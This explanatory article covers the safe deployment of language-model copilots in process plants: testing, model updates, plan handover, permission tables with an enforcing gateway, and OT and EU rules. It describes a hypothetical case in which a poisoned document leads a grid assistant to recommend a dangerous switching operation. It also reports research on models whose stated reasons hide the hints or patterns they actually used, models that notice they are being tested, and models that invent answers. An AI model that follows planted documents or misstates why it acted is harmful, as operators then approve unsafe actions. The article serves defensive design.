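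Engineers can limit the problem by sending plant readings to the model in a fixed format and accepting only structured commands, such as an instrument name and a value. They should also vary the wording in acceptance tests. If each of 299 independent trials uses a randomly chosen wording and all succeed, the 1 percent upper bound on failures applies to that mix of wordings. Testing a single fault with five phrasings still counts as testing one fault. Fixed formats are well established in software, but they do not make the model consistent. The models in AeroCopilotBench used a fixed set of tools, and their results still varied.

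Models also differ widely in how often they guess. In Artificial Analysis's tests in autumn 2026, some leading models guessed on 4 percent of the questions they could not answer correctly, while another guessed on 59 percent. A copilot that invents a pump's maximum pressure is more dangerous than one that declines to answer. Giving the model access to manuals helps only if it uses them correctly, and the pilots in Arnold and colleagues' experiment crashed despite having a large library. The display should therefore show the passage each answer is based on so that the operator can check it.

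The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) says that models often suspect they are being tested, which weakens acceptance tests.

A model update can also invalidate earlier evidence. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent between two versions released three months apart. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says that evidence about one configuration of a robot may not hold after a material change. For a copilot, material changes include changes to its instructions or to the documents it consults.

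Frequent updates limit how much anyone can learn from experience. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, no version runs for more than about 2,190 hours. Even if a version runs that long without a failure, that record shows only that its failure rate is below about one in 730 hours.

The plant can specify a fixed model version in its contract and treat each new version like a retrained controller, which starts again in shadow mode. Change reviews of this kind are routine in process plants. They are harder to apply to a model that runs on the supplier's computers, because the supplier may withdraw the old version before the plant has finished testing the new one.

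### Explanations that do not match the cause

A copilot can explain its actions more fluently than any earlier controller, but the explanation may be untrue. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports that models shown examples in which the correct answer was always option A chose A more often, and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint inserted into a question, its stated reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

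Suppose a copilot recommends lowering the water tank's setpoint and says the reason is that demand will fall in the evening. It might have based the recommendation on a similar event in its examples and not used the demand forecast at all. The operator could check the forecast, find it correct and approve a change that does not follow from it.

As with any opaque controller, operators should rely more on what they can check against the plant than on the copilot's stated reasons. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest a "what if" display that shows the consequences of following the copilot's advice. A conventional plant model could calculate those consequences independently of the copilot.

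Transparent displays have helped people judge an agent's proposals, but this benefit did not appear in the Norwegian experiment, where the agent ran long procedures. Displays for copilots therefore need their own tests with working crews.

### Taking over a half-finished plan

When an operator takes over from a PID controller, the main things to transfer are the valve position and the setpoint. A copilot, however, may be halfway through a plan. Suppose it is switching the water tank's supply from the main pump to the backup in four steps: raise the level to 75 percent, start the backup pump, stop the main pump and return the level to 60 percent. If the operator takes over after the second step, both pumps are running and the setpoint is still 75 percent. The ordinary display shows both conditions but not that they were meant to be temporary.

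Engineers should keep the copilot's plan outside the language model, in a conventional program that records each step, its status and the settings before the change. When the operator takes over, this program cancels all pending commands and shows the remaining steps. Engineers also need to decide in advance what the plant should do if the plan stops at each step. If it stops with two pumps running, for example, the level controller may need a lower limit on the valve opening.

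Stopping is not always the safe choice. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with a person. A robot that has lifted a heavy part may need to set it down before anyone takes over.

This remedy has a sound basis because many plants already use programs that track the steps of conventional sequences, but it has had much less testing with copilots. The chemical plant and mountain airport experiments did not include a takeover partway through an AI's plan, and the European flights mainly tested transfers from the pilot to the machine.

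### When the copilot reads something false

A conventional controller takes its inputs from sensors that engineers have chosen. A copilot may also read manuals, maintenance notes and messages, which gives an attacker more ways to influence it. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a hypothetical case in which someone alters a document that a power grid's AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends a dangerous switching operation that looks like normal procedure, and an operator under time pressure approves it.

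Requiring consent is therefore not enough protection. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which limits the copilot's permissions, connections and possible effects and provides a way to undo its actions. These measures are well-tried ways to contain other software and work even if nobody notices the false document. They cannot prevent harm from a bad command that the copilot is permitted to give, so its permissions must be narrow enough that the plant can tolerate such a command.

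### A permission table for a distillation column

Whoever installs a copilot can put these decisions into a permission table. For example, the table might cover a distillation column that separates methanol from water. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises through a stack of trays, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. Some of this liquid, the reflux, flows back down the column to improve the separation. If too much vapour rises, it holds the liquid up on the trays, and the column floods and stops separating properly.

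PID controllers hold the steam and reflux flows at their setpoints, and the normal steam flow is 10 tonnes an hour. A separate trip shuts off the steam if the pressure gets too high. The copilot's permissions might look like this (the limits are invented):

| Action | Copilot's authority | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Explain an alarm or warn of flooding | Informs | Shows the readings and documents it used |
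| Make a small change to steam or reflux | Acts alone | At most 1% of normal flow in any hour |
| Make a larger change to steam or reflux | Acts after consent | At most 5% in any hour; proposals expire after 5 minutes |
| Cut steam once flooding has begun | Acts unless vetoed within 30 seconds | No lower than 8 tonnes an hour |
| Start up, shut down or change the purity target | Recommends | Operator enters each command |
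| Change alarm limits, controller tuning or this table | Recommends to an engineer | Change review |
| Bypass a trip or interlock | None | No connection to the protection system |

A small conventional program, the gateway, sits between the copilot and the control system and enforces the limits. Instructing the language model to stay within them is not enough, because it may misread the instructions or follow a false document instead. The gateway is a kind of runtime monitor that also records every proposal, decision and result.

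Suppose the pressure difference between the bottom and top of the column starts to rise, and the copilot predicts flooding in 20 minutes. It proposes cutting the steam from 10 to 9.6 tonnes an hour. This happens in the following steps:

1. The gateway checks that the sensors are working and that steam is on the list of permitted changes.
2. The cut is 4 percent, so the gateway asks for the operator's consent.
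3. The operator sees the proposed flow, the rising pressure difference and the predicted result, and approves after 3 minutes.
4. The gateway checks the sensors again and sends 9.6 to the steam controller as its new setpoint.
5. Ten minutes later, the copilot proposes a further cut to 9.4. The total would be 6 percent in an hour, so the gateway refuses, and the operator decides whether to make the change by hand.

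The hourly limits matter because small steps add up. If each command could change the steam flow by 1 percent of normal and there were no hourly limit, the copilot could cut the flow from 10 to 9 tonnes an hour in ten minutes without anyone's approval.

The copilot cuts the steam during flooding unless the operator vetoes it, because waiting for consent could make the flooding worse. The steam cut has a lower limit, because with too little vapour the liquid falls through the holes in the trays and the column again stops separating. If the copilot wrongly detects flooding, the plant loses some product, but the trip still protects against high pressure.

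A single takeover button should remove all the copilot's permissions to act but leave its explanations available. The plant can introduce each row in stages and withdraw it separately. For example, if a copilot gives good steam advice, the plant might let it make small steam changes while still limiting it to recommending start-up steps.

### Principles for operational technology

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The guidance has four principles: understand AI and its risks, consider whether AI suits the particular use, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail.

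The agencies advise that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems, and that people remain responsible for safety. They also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent way in. A copilot that only gives advice can work this way, but one that changes setpoints needs a route back into the network. The gateway in the column example restricts that route, but the copilot is still less isolated than one that only reads data.

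The principles are not law, and they do not specify an acceptable failure rate or how many crews a test should include. A plant could follow all four and still need to work out whether its operators have enough time to veto a command.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will be binding on makers of robots and other machines from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Its original text gave the date as 14 January, which was later corrected.

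The regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, as well as machines that use such systems for safety functions. One example is a camera system that learns to detect people and stops a robot before it hits them. The wording leaves unclear whether the requirement covers systems that stop learning before they go on sale.

A machine that can act with some autonomy must not go beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. Makers must also provide a way to record data about safety-related decisions, which would help investigators find out what a robot's software did before an accident.

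These rules matter more for robots and excavators than for the distillation column, which has no moving parts of its own. They also give makers a reason to leave safety functions to conventional equipment. A robot that uses a language model to choose which part to pick, but a conventional system to stop when someone comes near, may not need the independent assessment for machine learning.

### How much authority to grant

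The first argument for giving copilots more authority is that asking people for consent takes time and effort. If the column's copilot needs consent six times an hour and each decision takes 2 minutes, an operator spends 2.4 hours of a 12-hour shift on approvals. Operators who face 72 requests in a shift may stop reading them, in which case requiring consent slows the work without making it much safer. Google's data-centre operators asked for direct control partly because carrying out the AI's recommendations took too much effort.

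People can also respond too slowly. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, participants without AI needed more than four minutes on average to take the first step after the pressure control failed. A copilot that made the first safe adjustment itself would save some of that time. Models are improving quickly, and Russ Ford expects that AI may soon be able to take on more responsibility than many organisations are willing to give it.

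The case for caution is that operators can override a copilot's mistake only if they notice it in time. AI advice seems to have reduced people's awareness of the plant even when they made every move themselves. An agent that handled routine problems would give them less practice and make it harder for them to take over. Regulators have not settled the matter either. EASA, for example, allows for AI that acts on its own in its framework but plans to limit how critical the AI's functions can be at first.

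Like the other side, Russ Ford wants clear limits, proof at each step and explicit rules on what AI may recommend, what it may execute and when people or existing automation take precedence. They disagree mainly about how much evidence should come before each increase in the AI's authority, and Honeywell has a commercial interest in the answer.

On present evidence, the case for closed-loop control is strongest for small, reversible changes in plants with independent protection, where a bad command wastes some product or energy and engineers can learn from it. The case is much weaker for start-ups, unfamiliar faults and anything that disables protection, because errors there have serious consequences and models have been tested least in those conditions.

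Borouge and Honeywell could help settle how far to go by publishing the agent's record at Ruwais. The most useful data would be the number of interventions, false detections and overrides, the operators' reasons for each override, and how long crews took to recover when the agent was wrong.
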